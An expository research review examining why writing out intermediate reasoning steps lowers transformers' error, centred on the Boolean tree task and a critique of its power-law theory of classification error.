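# Why writing out intermediate steps reduces prediction error in transformers: evidence from synthetic deduction tasks

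## Direct prediction, reasoning traces and synthetic tasks

A reasoning trace is the series of intermediate steps that a language model writes before its final answer. In large language models, it is usually called chain-of-thought. In direct prediction, the model gives its answer straight after the question. On arithmetic, logic and other problems that take several steps, models that write a trace often make fewer errors than models that answer directly.

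It isn't obvious why writing out intermediate steps reduces prediction error. In a problem with three statements, called the root, X2 and X5, the rules might be that X2 is always the opposite of the root and X5 is always the opposite of X2. If the root is true, then X2 is false and X5 is true. (Each statement is a node in the deduction, and its truth value is the node's state.) A person working out X5 might first write "X2 is false", but that line follows from the root and the rules, so it adds no information about the problem. Prystawski, Li and Goodman (2023), in *Why think step by step?*, raise the same puzzle about human reasoning, which improves our inferences even though it brings in no new data from the world.

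An ideal predictor would gain nothing from the extra line, so the benefit must come from a limit on what real networks can compute before they answer or on what they can learn from a finite number of examples.

### How a transformer arrives at an answer

Nearly all current language models are transformers, a type of neural network that takes a text and assigns a probability to every token that could come next. A token is a short piece of text, such as a word, part of a word or a digit. To produce a whole answer, a program picks one token according to those probabilities, adds it to the end of the text, and runs the network again on the longer text.

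The network turns each token into a vector (a list of numbers) and passes the vectors through a fixed number of layers. In each layer, an operation called attention lets every position use information from the positions before it. The network then converts the top layer's output at the last position into probabilities for the next token.

Once the model has written "X2=0", later runs of the network can attend to those tokens just as they attend to the question. Under direct prediction, the network has to get from the root to X5 by the time it produces the answer. With a trace, it can work out X2, write it down, and then apply only the last rule. *Show Your Work* (Nye, Andreassen and colleagues, 2021) attributes at least part of the trouble that models of the time had with multi-step calculation to their fixed number of layers, because the network can't spend longer on a hard question than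 on an easy one before it starts to answer.

The two common ways of picking the token are greedy decoding and sampling. Greedy decoding, which *Text Generation* (Wiegmann, Hagen and colleagues, 2024) gives as the simplest, always takes the most probable token. Sampling draws a token at random in proportion to the probabilities. The choice affects the error. If the network gives the right answer a probability of 0.9, greedy decoding is right every time on that question, and sampling is wrong one time in ten.

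Researchers usually score a model by its test error, the share of wrong answers on problems that were not in its training data. A reasoning trace can raise this error, because each extra step is another chance to make a mistake. If a model gets each of ten steps right 95% of the time, independently, it gets all ten right only about 60% of the time. So when a trace lowers the error on the final answer, the individual steps must be much easier than the whole question.

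### Two training targets

A transformer learns from finished texts. For each token the model should learn to produce, the training program adjusts the network's parameters to raise the probability the network gives that token. More exactly, it lowers the sum of the negative logarithms of these probabilities, and *Formal Algorithms for Transformers* (2022) gives the full procedure. The text the model should learn to produce is called the training target. An experimenter can train a model for either direct prediction or a reasoning trace by changing this target.

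| | Direct prediction | Reasoning trace |
|---|---|---|
| Question | root = 1, target X5 | root = 1, target X5 |
| Training target | X5 = 1 | X2 = 0, X5 = 1 |
| What training pushes up | $\log p(\text{answer} \mid \text{question})$ | $\log p(\text{trace} \mid \text{question}) + \log p(\text{answer} \mid \text{trace}, \text{question})$ |

The deduction in the table is a small piece of the Boolean tree task that *How does Chain of Thought decompose complex tasks?* (Nadgir, Balasubramanian and Chaudhari, 2026) uses to vary the shape of the trace. The formulas come from *The Kinetics of Reasoning* (Pengmei, Mavromatis and colleagues, 2025), which compares pairs of twelve-layer networks that differed only in whether they were trained to produce the answer alone or a trace as well. One task was to look up two facts in a row, such as where a person works and then where that employer has its headquarters.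 The test used entities that had appeared in single facts but never in a two-step training example. The answer-only network got 0% of these right and the network with traces got 100%. But when the task was to find the one entity that met two conditions, neither network got above about 1%.

Training and testing differ in a way that particularly affects traces. During training, the network predicts each step from a text in which all earlier steps are correct. At test time, it starts with only the question and must continue from its own earlier steps, including any mistakes.

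Researchers had models write out their work before today's reasoning models existed. Nye and colleagues called the space for intermediate steps a scratchpad. To teach a model to add 29 and 57, they gave it a target that recorded each column's digit and carry before the sum. On evaluating polynomials, a fine-tuned model (one trained on general text and then on the task) got 31.8% right directly and 50.7% with a scratchpad. Wei, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models*, then got traces without further training by putting a few worked solutions in the prompt. Eight of them more than doubled the largest models' score on a set of grade-school word problems, although models of the time with far fewer than 100 billion parameters gained nothing. Researchers soon began using models' own traces in training. *Correct Answers, Invalid Traces*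 (2026) follows this work from STaR, a 2022 method that trained a model on its own traces that ended in the right answer, to DeepSeek-R1-Zero, whose training rewarded correct answers and the right format regardless of what the trace contained. *Amplified Does Not Mean Predictive* (2026) describes how models such as DeepSeek-R1, Kimi-k1.5 and Qwen3 now write long traces in which they backtrack and correct themselves.

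The scratchpad experiments by Nye and colleagues also tested length generalization, which is accuracy on problems that need more steps than any problem seen in training. They trained models on sums of up to eight digits and tested them on nine and ten. Models without a scratchpad failed completely on the longer sums, while models with one improved steadily as their size increased. This test is stricter than ordinary test accuracy because a model that has only learned the typical answers to eight-digit sums cannot use them to solve ten-digit sums.

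### Training on traces and writing them

The two columns of the table differ in two ways. The network with traces had richer training material, and it also writes out steps when tested. Either difference alone could lower the error.

Deng, Choi and Shieber (2024), in *From Explicit CoT to Implicit CoT*, started with a model that wrote full traces for multiplication. They then deleted the trace a few tokens at a time from the left, training further after each cut, until only the question and answer remained. GPT-2 Small, which has 117 million parameters, learned to multiply nine-digit numbers with 99% accuracy without writing any steps. The same model scored 0% when trained without traces from the start.

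Bai, Pres and colleagues (2025), in *Why Can't Transformers Learn Multiplication?*, looked inside a much smaller network with two layers. After the same treatment, it reached 100% on four-digit numbers, against less than 1% for answer-only training. Going up to twelve layers did not help the answer-only network. That network learned the digits at the two ends of the product but got stuck on the middle ones, which depend on many pairs of digits at once. When Bai and colleagues left traces out altogether and added a training signal that rewarded the network for keeping track of the running sum internally, it learned to multiply. In this case, then, the network was already large enough to do the calculation but had lacked a training signal that led it there.

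Training on traces and then removing them works less well on grade-school word problems than on multiplication. On the word problems, Deng and colleagues got 38% accuracy from Mistral 7B with answer-only training, 51% when they trained on traces and then removed them, and 68% when the model wrote its steps. The model therefore kept 13 points of the 30-point gain without writing a trace. The other 17 points require written steps, or at least a better method of absorbing them than this one.

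Studies of robots and software agents also separate the benefit of training on traces from the benefit of writing them when acting. In *Training Strategies for Efficient Embodied Reasoning*, Chen, Belkhale and colleagues (2025) trained robot controllers on traces but left the trace out of some training examples so that the controller could also act without one. In simulation, it did about as well without a trace as a controller that always wrote one (both succeeded around 90% of the time), but on real robots full traces still did better. In *Where Do CoT Training Gains Land in LLM based Agents?*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) tracked language-model agents as they were trained on traces. Actions were better when chosen with a trace, but those chosen without one improved at the same rate, so writing the trace accounted for none of the improvement over time.

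Putting the trace after the answer isolates the training effect, because the trace can't influence a choice already made. When Wei and colleagues did this with prompts alone, accuracy fell back to about the level of direct prediction. *Where Do Embodied Decisions Come From?* (2026) reports using the same order in training, with a navigation model that outputs its decision before its explanation, and the decisions improved. This difference is what one would expect if the explanations improved decisions by changing the network's parameters during training.

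Prystawski and colleagues isolated the effect of writing out intermediate steps by querying the same trained network both directly and after it had generated intermediate values. Since the parameters were identical, any difference between the two had to come from the writing. The difference was large for some kinds of training data.

### What synthetic tasks control and what they leave out

Most of this evidence comes from synthetic tasks, which are problems that a program generates from explicit rules. Their main advantage is that the experimenter knows exactly what the model has seen. Commercial language models are trained on vast amounts of mostly undisclosed text, so when one solves a puzzle, nobody can be sure that it hadn't already seen that puzzle or a similar one. Zhang, Neubig and Yue (2025), in *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models*,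 avoided this problem by training their own 100-million-parameter models on problems with two to ten arithmetic operations and testing them on problems with up to twenty.

Their generator also separates structure from wording. It first builds a graph of which quantities depend on which, then turns the graph into a story about animals in a zoo or teachers in a school. Either the graph or the story can change while the other stays the same. Because the program has the correct value at every node, it can check each step of a trace as well as the final answer, and so detect when a model reaches a correct answer through incorrect steps.

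This control also limits what the results can show. The networks are often tiny, and the one that Nadgir and colleagues trained on the Boolean tree had two layers. The rules never change, the wording is unambiguous, and each question has one right answer. Nadgir and colleagues accordingly restrict their theory to tasks where a model can already tell which next steps are plausible and only has to choose among them. They say creative writing, for example, may fall outside it.

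Most of these experiments also omit a less visible case that may matter more, in which the model produces its own traces instead of imitating correct ones. DeepSeek-R1-Zero was trained this way, with no reward for making the steps valid. Findings about which traces are best to teach don't necessarily apply to the traces such a model produces.

Still, training on synthetic tasks can help with ordinary problems. In *How Deep Can LLMs Learn to Reason?* (2026), further training on synthetic logic puzzles raised a language model's average on real-world benchmarks from 49.4% to 60.1% when the puzzles used statements about "all" and "some". Puzzles built from plain if-then rules raised it only to about 52%. This is evidence that skills carry over, and weaker evidence that traces help for the same reason in synthetic and ordinary problems.

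### Candidate explanations

The explanations on offer locate the benefit of a trace in different places, and several could hold at once.

Nadgir and colleagues argue that a model's error grows with the number of options it must distinguish, so a reasoning trace reduces error by replacing one choice among many answers with several choices among a few.

Prystawski and colleagues argue that a reasoning trace chains local knowledge. It connects facts that rarely appear together in the training data through intermediate facts that do appear with each of them.

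*The Dichotomy Between Pattern Recognition and Step-by-Step Reasoning* (2026), from the Pennsylvania group that built the Boolean tree, proposes that a trace that keeps restating the current state of the problem leaves fewer patterns to learn, because each new step can depend on a short stretch of recent text.

A transformer that writes out intermediate steps can carry out more operations in sequence than its layers allow in a single pass, because each written token goes back in at the bottom layer. This is the idea behind *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems* (2024).

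*Let's Think Dot by Dot* (Pfau, Merrill and Bowman, 2024) showed that rows of meaningless dots could replace a reasoning trace on two algorithmic tasks. This suggests that the added computation can help whatever the tokens contain, although the networks learned to use the dots only under special training. Wei and colleagues had found no benefit from dots in the large models of 2022, but *Reading Between the Dots* (Brauer, Verdun and Marks, 2026) reports that some newer large models gain accuracy from such filler without any training for it.

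## The Boolean tree task: writing down every node on the path

Nadgir and colleagues built the Boolean tree task to test their claim that a trace helps by replacing one large choice with several small ones. They published it in April 2026 and presented it at the machine learning conference ICML. The task lets them vary the number of options the network has at each step of a trace while keeping the number of steps fixed.

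### How the task works

The tree branches down from a single node, the root, to the leaves, which have no nodes below them. Every node is either true (1) or false (0). Each branch either copies or reverses the value of the node above it. These rules stay the same for every question about a given tree but are never included in the questions, so a network has to learn them from examples.

The root's value changes from question to question. Each question comes with a context $v$, a list of ten numbers drawn at random between −1 and 1. A second list of ten numbers, $w$, is fixed and does not appear in the question. The root is true if the dot product $v \cdot w$ is positive. This is the sum obtained by multiplying each number in $v$ by its counterpart in $w$ and adding the products.

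Suppose the sum for some context is 0.8 and the question is what X5 equals. The sum is positive, so the root is 1. Each of the two branches on the path reverses the value, so X2 = 0 and X5 = 1. If the sum were negative, all three values would flip.

As in the earlier table, the direct network is trained to output "X5=1", and the network with traces is trained to output "X2=0" followed by "X5=1". The network with traces has to learn more about the tree than the direct network does. The question mentions only X5, so it must also learn that the path to X5 runs through X2. On a deeper tree, it writes every node on the path, from the one just below the root down to the leaf.

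### Training and testing

The networks are small versions of GPT-2 with well under a million parameters. They have two layers, each with four attention heads that run in parallel, and represent each token as a vector of 64 numbers. A learned linear map turns the context $v$ into one such vector, which takes the place of the first token. The text naming the target leaf comes next.

Nadgir and colleagues trained each network on $15{,}000 \times n^{0.7}$ examples, where $n$ is the tree depth (the number of steps from the root to a leaf). They went through these examples 20 times in training, then tested the network with greedy decoding on 5,000 new questions. Each reported result is an average over ten runs, each with its own copy and reverse rules, training set, and test set.

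The test questions use the same tree as the training questions but have new contexts, so they measure whether a network can handle a new list of ten numbers. They don't measure length generalization.

A tree of depth $n$ has $3^n$ leaves, and this number grows much faster with depth than the amount of training data. At depth 3, there are 27 leaves and about 32,400 training examples, or roughly 1,200 per leaf if the questions cover the leaves evenly. At depth 5, there are 243 leaves and only about 190 examples per leaf. Having fewer examples per leaf could by itself raise the error on deeper trees, so the informative comparisons are between trees of the same depth.

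### Balanced and unbalanced trees

The degree of a node is the number of branches that leave it. In a balanced tree, every node above the leaves has degree 3. To make unbalanced trees, Nadgir and colleagues kept the depth and the number of leaves the same but moved the branching towards the top. In these trees, nodes on the first $k-1$ levels have degree 3, all the remaining branching is on level $k$, and each node between that level and the leaves has a single branch. The structure score is $k/n$.

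With a depth of 3, this gives three possible trees:

| Structure score | Degree at each level | Leaves | Nodes below the root | Training examples per first-level node |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3, 3, 3 | 27 | 39 | about 10,800 |
| 2/3 | 3, 9, 1 | 27 | 57 | about 10,800 |
| 1/3 | 27, 1, 1 | 27 | 81 | about 1,200 |

Networks with traces made the fewest errors when the score was 1, and their error fell as the branching became more even. Nadgir and colleagues had predicted this. In their theory, the error at each step grows as a power of the number of options, so for a fixed number of steps and leaves, the total error is smallest when every step has the same number of options.

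Traces list three nodes in all three trees, and the number of training examples is the same. Longer traces or more training examples therefore can't explain the balanced tree's lower error.

However, the number of nodes also changes with the score. At depth 3, the balanced tree has 39 nodes below the root and the least balanced one has 81. At depth 5, the counts are 363 and 1,215. Each node has its own copy or reverse rule, which the network must learn from the same number of examples. The balanced tree might produce fewer errors because it offers fewer options at a time, or because it contains fewer rules.

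The theory covers only the first of these, because it assumes the model already knows the tree. The measured error also includes mistakes from not having learned the tree fully. In their October 2026 follow-up, Nadgir and colleagues acknowledge that the earlier work doesn't explain how a model could learn all the branches of a large tree from limited data. They also find, on a different synthetic task, that the number of examples a transformer needs grows in proportion to the number of distinct transitions it has to learn. This makes the number of rules a serious rival explanation for the Boolean tree result. One could separate the two explanations by giving each tree training data in proportion to its number of nodes and checking whether the balanced tree still has lower error.

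The first step may also matter more than the others, because it is the only one that requires the context. Every later step copies or reverses a value that the network has already written. If the first value is wrong, the final answer will be wrong unless a second mistake cancels it. In the tree with 27 first-level nodes, each of them appears in about 1,200 examples, compared with 10,800 when there are three. This could explain part of the high error on the least balanced tree, but not why error is lower on the balanced tree than on the middle one, since their first levels are identical.

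### When all the branching is on one level

Nadgir and colleagues found that networks with traces often made fewer errors than direct prediction even on the least balanced tree, which does not fit the theory. In that tree, the network picks one of 27 branches at the first step, and from there only one path leads down. A direct-prediction network also has to tell 27 leaves apart, so the trace should bring no benefit.

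They call this odd and suggest that the tokenizer, the program that cuts text into tokens, is responsible. They used byte-pair encoding, which starts from very small pieces of text and repeatedly merges the pair that occurs together most often, until it reaches a set vocabulary size. A step such as "X1843=0" may take up several tokens. If the tokenizer cut the name into "X18" and "43", for instance, the network would make two smaller choices instead of one large one, first among the possible beginnings and then among the endings that go with that beginning.

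Nadgir and colleagues checked how the branching of the task relates to the branching of the tokenized text. They tokenized all possible traces and arranged them in a prefix tree, where traces that begin with the same tokens share a path until the first token where they differ. The number of branches at each point is therefore the number of tokens that could come next. Tasks with a higher degree produced prefix trees with a higher degree.

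This supports the general idea that the shape of the task carries over into the network's token-by-token choices. It gives weaker support to their explanation of the odd result, because the tokenizer in the check had a vocabulary of 500 tokens and the one used in training had 5,000. A larger vocabulary can hold longer pieces of text in a single token, though Nadgir and colleagues point out in the October paper that the model then has to distinguish between more valid tokens at each step. With 5,000 tokens available and only 81 nodes to name, the training tokenizer may have been less likely to split the names in a small tree.

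A more direct test would give every node state its own single token. If the tokenizer explanation is right, the advantage of traces on the least balanced tree should then disappear.

### Why a direct answer needs no long computation

In this task, the direct-prediction network does not need to work through the levels of the tree inside its two layers, so the number of levels does not explain why it fails.

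Reversing a value twice gives back the original value. The whole path from the root to a leaf therefore amounts to a single copy or a single reversal, depending on whether the number of reversals along it is even or odd. The path to X5 contains two reversals, so X5 always equals the root, and a network that has learned this can ignore X2. For any leaf $k$,

$$x_k = \text{root} \oplus s_k,$$

where $s_k$ is 1 if the path contains an odd number of reversals and 0 otherwise, and $\oplus$ means that the root's value flips when $s_k$ is 1.

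Direct prediction thus requires the sign of $v \cdot w$, one stored bit for each leaf, and at most one flip. A deeper tree has more leaves, so the number of stored bits grows from 27 at depth 3 to 243 at depth 5, which is still very little even for a network this small. The calculation for any one leaf stays the same length, so the extra sequential operations that a transformer gains by writing out steps cannot explain the gap here.

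The theory also fits the direct network only loosely. Nadgir and colleagues set the number of options in direct prediction equal to the number of possible answers, which they take to be $3^n$ for this task. But the question already names the leaf, so the network only has to decide whether its value is 0 or 1. The $3^n$ is the number of leaves whose bits the network must remember. In their conference slides, Nadgir and colleagues write that a trace is worthwhile only if the mapping from input to output is not smooth and the problem breaks down into simpler steps. This condition suits the task better. The mapping for any single leaf is simple, since the answer changes only where $v \cdot w$ crosses zero, but the task is difficult because two leaves with similar names can have opposite bits.

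If the direct network can represent the solution, the difficulty must be in learning it. The structure of the task suggests one reason. With random rules, about half the leaves equal the root and half equal its opposite, so the context, averaged over all the leaves, gives almost no information about the answer. A network can't easily learn $w$ first and the leaf bits afterwards, because $w$ has a visible effect only once the network treats the leaves differently.

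The first step of a trace in a balanced tree is easier in this respect. There are only three first-level nodes, and at least two of them must follow the same rule, so the context and the first written value are correlated even before the network can tell the nodes apart. Nadgir and colleagues did not measure whether this correlation explains the faster learning. One could check by recording when during training each network's output begins to depend on the sign of $v \cdot w$.

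### More labels in each example

A label is a correct value that the training data supplies. In the tree of depth 3, a direct-prediction example contains one label, and an example with a trace contains three. The network trained on traces therefore gets more information about the tree from the same number of questions.

The additional labels also make each example more informative. From "X2=0" followed by "X5=1", the network can learn that the branch between them reverses the value, without any information about $w$. If the example contains only "X5=1", the network can learn nothing about the bit for X5 unless it can already work out the root from the context.

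Hanneke, Mehalel and Moran (2026), in *Sample Complexity of Autoregressive Reasoning*, show that labels of this kind can make a large difference in principle. They study a learner that must predict the last symbol produced by an unknown rule, which someone has applied $T$ times in a row. In one version the training examples show only the last symbol, and in the other they show all $T$. The test is the same in both. When the learner sees only the last symbol, the number of examples it needs can grow with $T$ at almost any rate from not at all to linearly. When it sees every symbol, the number it needs is at most

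$$\frac{c}{\epsilon}\left(\log\frac{1}{\epsilon} + \log\frac{1}{\delta}\right).$$

Here $\epsilon$ is the error the learner may make, $\delta$ is the chance that training fails to reach it, and $c$ depends on the set of rules under consideration. The length $T$ does not appear. (The result requires that the set of rules have a finite VC dimension, a standard measure of how many different patterns a set of rules can fit.)

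The theorem shows that intermediate labels can reduce the amount of data needed even though the final test is unchanged. This result is for a suitable learning method, and a transformer trained in the usual way may get less out of the data. The theorem also doesn't establish how much the extra labels help on the Boolean tree, where direct prediction has a short solution at any depth. *CoT Information* (2025) also treats the trace as an additional training signal, and proposes a measure of how much better a learner can distinguish between candidate rules when it sees the trace as well as the answer.

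This confound can't explain why balanced trees produce fewer errors than unbalanced trees of the same depth, because both have the same number of labels per example. The labels may still differ in usefulness, since nine leaves share each first-level node in the balanced tree. Traces do provide more labels than direct prediction, so the extra labels could account for some or all of the gap between those two methods, including the odd advantage of traces on the least balanced tree.

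Putting the trace after the answer, as Wei and colleagues did with prompts, would help separate the two effects. *Distilling Reasoning Ability from Large Language Models with Adaptive Thinking* (2024) describes this order for small language models trained on larger models' explanations. In the Boolean tree, the training target would become "X5=1" followed by "X2=0", which keeps every label. If the error stayed close to that of direct prediction, the benefit would have to come from writing the steps first. If it fell to the level of the usual traces, the labels would be enough to explain the benefit. One complication, which the same paper points out, is that the explanation adds to the training loss on examples the model gets wrong, so training puts more weight on those examples.

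Another common control replaces the content of the trace with filler. Valle and Reid (2026) did this in *Protoreasoning in Tiny Transformers*, using four-layer networks of about a million parameters. Their inputs were strings of nested brackets, which can be read as trees, and one task was to output the path to the deepest leaf. The traces removed one part of the tree after another until only the answer remained. One test used trees of middling depth, which Valle and Reid had left out of the training data. Networks without traces got 80.5% of these right, and networks with traces got 98.0%. Accuracy dropped to 4.3% when dots replaced the content of the traces.

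Extra tokens alone did not produce the gain in that task, and networks with dots did far worse than networks that predicted the answer directly. But when Valle and Reid held back the shallowest trees, whose traces have more steps than any in training, networks with traces got 21.6% right, compared with 39.6% for networks without them.

The same control on the Boolean tree would show whether extra tokens matter there, but it would not isolate the effect of the labels. Replacing "X2=0" with dots removes both the label from the training data and the written value that the network could have used for its next step.

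## Why several small choices can be easier than one large one

The prediction that balanced trees work best comes from a formula for how often a network picks wrongly among $m$ options. Nadgir and colleagues treat each step of a trace as a classification problem, in which the network picks one of several plausible continuations of the text so far. They first work out the error of a single choice, then add up the errors along a trace.

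### The error of a single choice

Suppose a network has learned from $D$ examples to sort inputs into $m$ classes. The inputs are points in a space where similar inputs lie close together. The intrinsic dimension $d$ is the number of independent directions in which the inputs vary, and it can be much smaller than the number of values used to store each one. *The Intrinsic Dimension of Images and Its Impact on Learning* (Pope, Zhu and colleagues, 2021) estimated that ImageNet photographs, each stored as 150,528 numbers, vary in only 26 to 43 directions.

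Nadgir and colleagues assume that every input has one correct class, that all classes have equally many training examples, and that the trained network gives the correct class a probability of about 1 on each of those examples. A new input lies some distance from the nearest training example of its class, and the network's confidence in that class may fall over that distance. The Lipschitz constant $K$ limits how fast it can fall. Over a distance $r$, the probability changes by at most $Kr$. If the network samples its answer, then

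$$\text{error} \le K \times (\text{average distance to the nearest training example of the same class}).$$

Both factors on the right grow with $m$.

The distance grows because each class has only $D/m$ examples. If a class fills a region of a given volume, each of its examples covers a volume proportional to $m/D$. The width of a $d$-dimensional region is proportional to the $d$-th root of its volume, so the typical distance is proportional to $(m/D)^{1/d}$.

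$K$ grows with the number of classes because they all have to fit into the same space. Between one class's region and the next, the probability of the first class has to drop from nearly 1 to nearly 0, and the drop is steeper when the gap is narrower. With $m$ regions in a space of fixed size, the two closest are at most about $m^{-1/d}$ apart, so $K$ grows at least as fast as $m^{1/d}$.

Multiplying the two gives

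$$\text{error} \lesssim c\, m^{2/d} D^{-1/d} = c \left(\frac{m^2}{D}\right)^{1/d},$$

where $c$ is a constant. The form on the right, which Nadgir and colleagues use in their slides, is the easier one to interpret: with twice as many classes, a network needs four times as many examples to keep the same error, whatever $d$ is.

The formula also applies to greedy decoding, which the Boolean tree experiment used. A greedy network makes an error only if the new input is farther than about $1/K$ from the nearest example of its class. By Markov's inequality, this happens with probability at most $K$ times the average distance, which is the same bound as before.

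### Whether the exponent should be 2/d or 1/d

Nadgir and colleagues use incompatible assumptions to get the two factors of $m^{1/d}$. For the distance, they hold the volume of each class fixed, so the whole space grows as classes are added. For $K$, they hold the volume of the whole space fixed, so each class shrinks.

Either assumption alone removes one of the factors. If the whole space is fixed, each class has $1/m$ of the volume and $1/m$ of the examples, so the distance between examples does not depend on $m$. If each class keeps its volume, the space grows with $m$ and the regions don't have to move closer together, so $K$ can stay the same. Either way, the error is proportional to $(m/D)^{1/d}$. Doubling the number of classes would then require twice as many examples for the same error, not four times as many, which an experimenter could check without knowing $d$.

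An older theorem also supports a single factor. Kontorovich and Weiss (2014), in *Maximum Margin Multiclass Nearest Neighbors*, studied the classifier that gives a new input the label of the closest training example. When every input has one correct class, their bound on its error is

$$\frac{4L}{D^{1/(d+1)}},$$

where $L$ is the Lipschitz constant of the true class probabilities and $d$ is a closely related measure of dimension. The number of classes does not appear, and the bound holds even for infinitely many. Adding classes can raise it only by raising $L$, which accounts for one factor of $m^{1/d}$.

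With either exponent, the argument gives only a lower bound on $K$, and Nadgir and colleagues explicitly assume that $K is close to that bound. This assumption isn't safe, because $K$ is the steepest slope anywhere in the space, and a trained network may have a few very steep places that have little to do with $m$.

The dependence on $D$ has more support, although it too starts as an upper bound. In *Explaining Neural Scaling Laws*, Bahri, Dyer and colleagues (2021) proved that the loss of a smooth network that fits its training data exactly falls at least as fast as $D^{-1/d}$. When they trained networks to imitate another network on inputs of known dimension, the loss fell much faster, with an exponent close to $4/d$. *A Neural Scaling Law from the Dimension of the Data Manifold* (2020) explains where the 4 can come from. If a model approximates a smooth function by linear pieces of width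 $s$, its error is proportional to $s^2$, so its squared error is proportional to $s^4$. The 4 may not carry over to a classifier's error rate, which is a different quantity from squared error, but the real curve can still be far below the bound.

### Tests on photographs and on a sphere

Nadgir and colleagues tested the formula on CIFAR-100, a collection of small photographs in 100 classes that also come sorted into 20 broader groups. They merged or split these groups to get tasks with different numbers of classes. For each task, they fine-tuned a small vision transformer (a transformer that takes images as input) that already had training on other photographs. The test error followed the curve

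$$0.036\, m^{0.31} + 0.02,$$

which gives about 8% for 5 classes and 11% for 20.

Setting $2/d = 0.31$ gives $d \approx 6.45$. Nadgir and colleagues call this close to the estimate by Pope and colleagues, which they quote as $15 \pm 5$, but it is outside that range. Pope and colleagues estimate 11, 18, 22 and 23 for CIFAR-100, depending on how many neighboring images the method compares, which would give exponents between 0.09 and 0.18. An exponent of $1/d$ would make the mismatch worse, since 0.31 would then imply a $d$ of about 3.2. The vision transformer's earlier training may have already reduced the images to fewer directions than their pixels have, which could explain the mismatch. The fitted curve also includes a constant, 0.02, that the theory doesn't predict and that affects the fitted exponent.

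In the second part of the test, Nadgir and colleagues merged the 100 original classes into groups at random. The error then stayed roughly the same however many groups there were. They explain that a random group might combine a fish with a tractor, so the class consists of separate regions scattered through the space, whereas the theory assumes one continuous region per class. This result would be hard to explain if the error depended on the number of labels. It seems to depend on how many separate regions the network must tell apart.

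Bahri and colleagues also merged CIFAR-100 classes into broader categories. The number of categories affected how well their networks performed, but not the exponent relating performance to $D$. This fits a formula in which $m$ and $D$ appear as separate factors.

The other test used artificial data. Nadgir and colleagues drew $m$ random points on a sphere as prototypes and labeled every other point by the prototype closest to it in direction. They trained a small network on these labels for different values of $m$ and $d$, and the errors lay near curves of the form $a\,m^{2/d} + b$. They set the exponent to $2/d$ in advance and fitted only $a$ and $b$, so the result shows that $2/d$ is compatible with the data, but another exponent might fit equally well. They also took $d$ to be the number of coordinates, although the surface of a sphere has one dimension fewer. With three coordinates,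 the surface is two-dimensional, so the theory's exponent should be 1 instead of 2/3.

Adding classes can improve accuracy. *Classification with many classes* (2015) finds this for data with many measurements and few examples, because weak features become detectable when they help to separate many classes. In one of its examples, the error fell from 16.6% with 13 classes to 13.0% with 15, then rose to 16.2% with 16. Nadgir and colleagues say their power law holds for any learning mechanism, which is too broad a claim.

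### From one choice to a trace

In the theory, direct prediction is a single choice among $N$ options, with an error of $c N^{2/d} D^{-1/d}$. A trace is a series of $n$ choices with $m_1, \dots, m_n$ options. By the union bound, the probability that at least one of them goes wrong is no more than the sum of their separate error probabilities:

$$E_{\text{trace}} \le c D^{-1/d} \sum_{k=1}^{n} m_k^{2/d}.$$

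Nadgir and colleagues use the same $c$, $D$ and $d$ for every step because one network performs them all. If every trace leads to a different answer, $N = m_1 m_2 \cdots m_n$. The error of direct prediction therefore depends on the product of the terms $m_k^{2/d}$, while the error of the trace depends on their sum, so the trace should have lower error when the product is larger.

Positive numbers with a fixed product have the smallest sum when they are all equal. For a given number of steps and leaves, the trace's error is therefore smallest when every step has the same degree. The table shows the calculation for 27 leaves, without the common factor $cD^{-1/d}$. That factor changes with $d$, so the numbers can be compared only within a column.

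| | $d=2$ | $d=4$ | $d=10$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct prediction, 27 options | 27 | 5.2 | 1.9 |
| Trace with degrees 3, 3, 3 | 9 | 5.2 | 3.7 |
| Trace with degrees 3, 9, 1 | 13 | 5.7 | 3.8 |
| Trace with degrees 27, 1, 1 | 29 | 7.2 | 3.9 |

The balanced tree has the lowest error of the three traces in every column. Many formulas without the exponent $2/d$ predict the same order, so the lower error that Nadgir and colleagues measured on balanced trees is weak evidence for that exponent.

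Not every error formula favors small choices. If the error were proportional to the logarithm of $m$, all the trees would tie with one another and with direct prediction, because the logarithms of the degrees add up to the logarithm of $N$. Kontorovich and Weiss prove a bound that depends on the number of classes only through its logarithm, as long as a fixed margin separates the classes. The case for small choices therefore depends on the margin shrinking as classes are added.

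To find the best degree for a task with a fixed $N$, suppose that every step has degree $m$. The trace then needs $\ln N / \ln m$ steps, and its total is

$$\frac{\ln N}{\ln m}\, m^{2/d}.$$

A larger degree means fewer steps, but each step is harder. Setting the derivative with respect to $m$ to zero gives $\frac{2}{d}\ln m = 1$, so the optimal degree is

$$m^* = e^{d/2}.$$

This is about 2.7 at $d=2$, 7.4 at $d=4$ and 148 at $d=10$.

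### The missing value of d

Whether a trace beats direct prediction depends heavily on $d$. With 27 leaves and degree 3, the trace is clearly better at $d=2$, equal at $d=4$ and worse at $d=10$. At $d=10$, a trace with degree 3 is better only when the tree depth is at least 13, which means about 1.6 million leaves or more.

In the Boolean tree task, traces often did better than direct prediction on small trees. The theory predicts the opposite if $d$ is 10, the natural first guess because the context is a list of ten independent numbers. It predicts that traces do better at tree depth 3 only if $d$ is below 4.

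A value that low is possible because only the sign of $v \cdot w$ affects the answer, so a network could learn to ignore the other nine directions of the context. But Nadgir and colleagues do not report measuring $d$ for this task, and without that measurement the theory is consistent with either outcome.

### The charge for a step with one option

A step with only one option still adds $1^{2/d} = 1$ to the sum, so the trace with degrees 27, 1 and 1 scores exactly 2 more than direct prediction in every column of the table.

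A classifier with only one class to choose from can't be wrong, so a formula for its error as a function of the number of classes, $m$, should give zero at $m=1$. The curve fitted to CIFAR-100 gives 5.6%. This flaw hardly matters when $m$ is large, but most steps in a trace have a small $m$.

The simplest repair is to subtract 1, so that each choice costs $m^{2/d} - 1$. At $d=10$, direct prediction then scores 0.93 and the balanced trace 0.74, so the trace wins after all. In fact, a trace can never lose under this version, whatever $d$ is, because for numbers $a_k$ of at least 1,

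$$\prod_k a_k - 1 \;\ge\; \sum_k (a_k - 1).$$

The optimal degree $e^{d/2}$ disappears as well, and the smallest possible degree is always best. The theory's predictions about when traces do harm therefore depend on how it models the easiest steps, where the power law is least reliable.

In practice, a network can still make an error at a step with only one option. To continue from "X2=0" to "X5=1", it must have learned that the branch reverses the value, even if X5 is the only node below X2. Such an error would come from not having learned the rules, a risk the theory leaves out.

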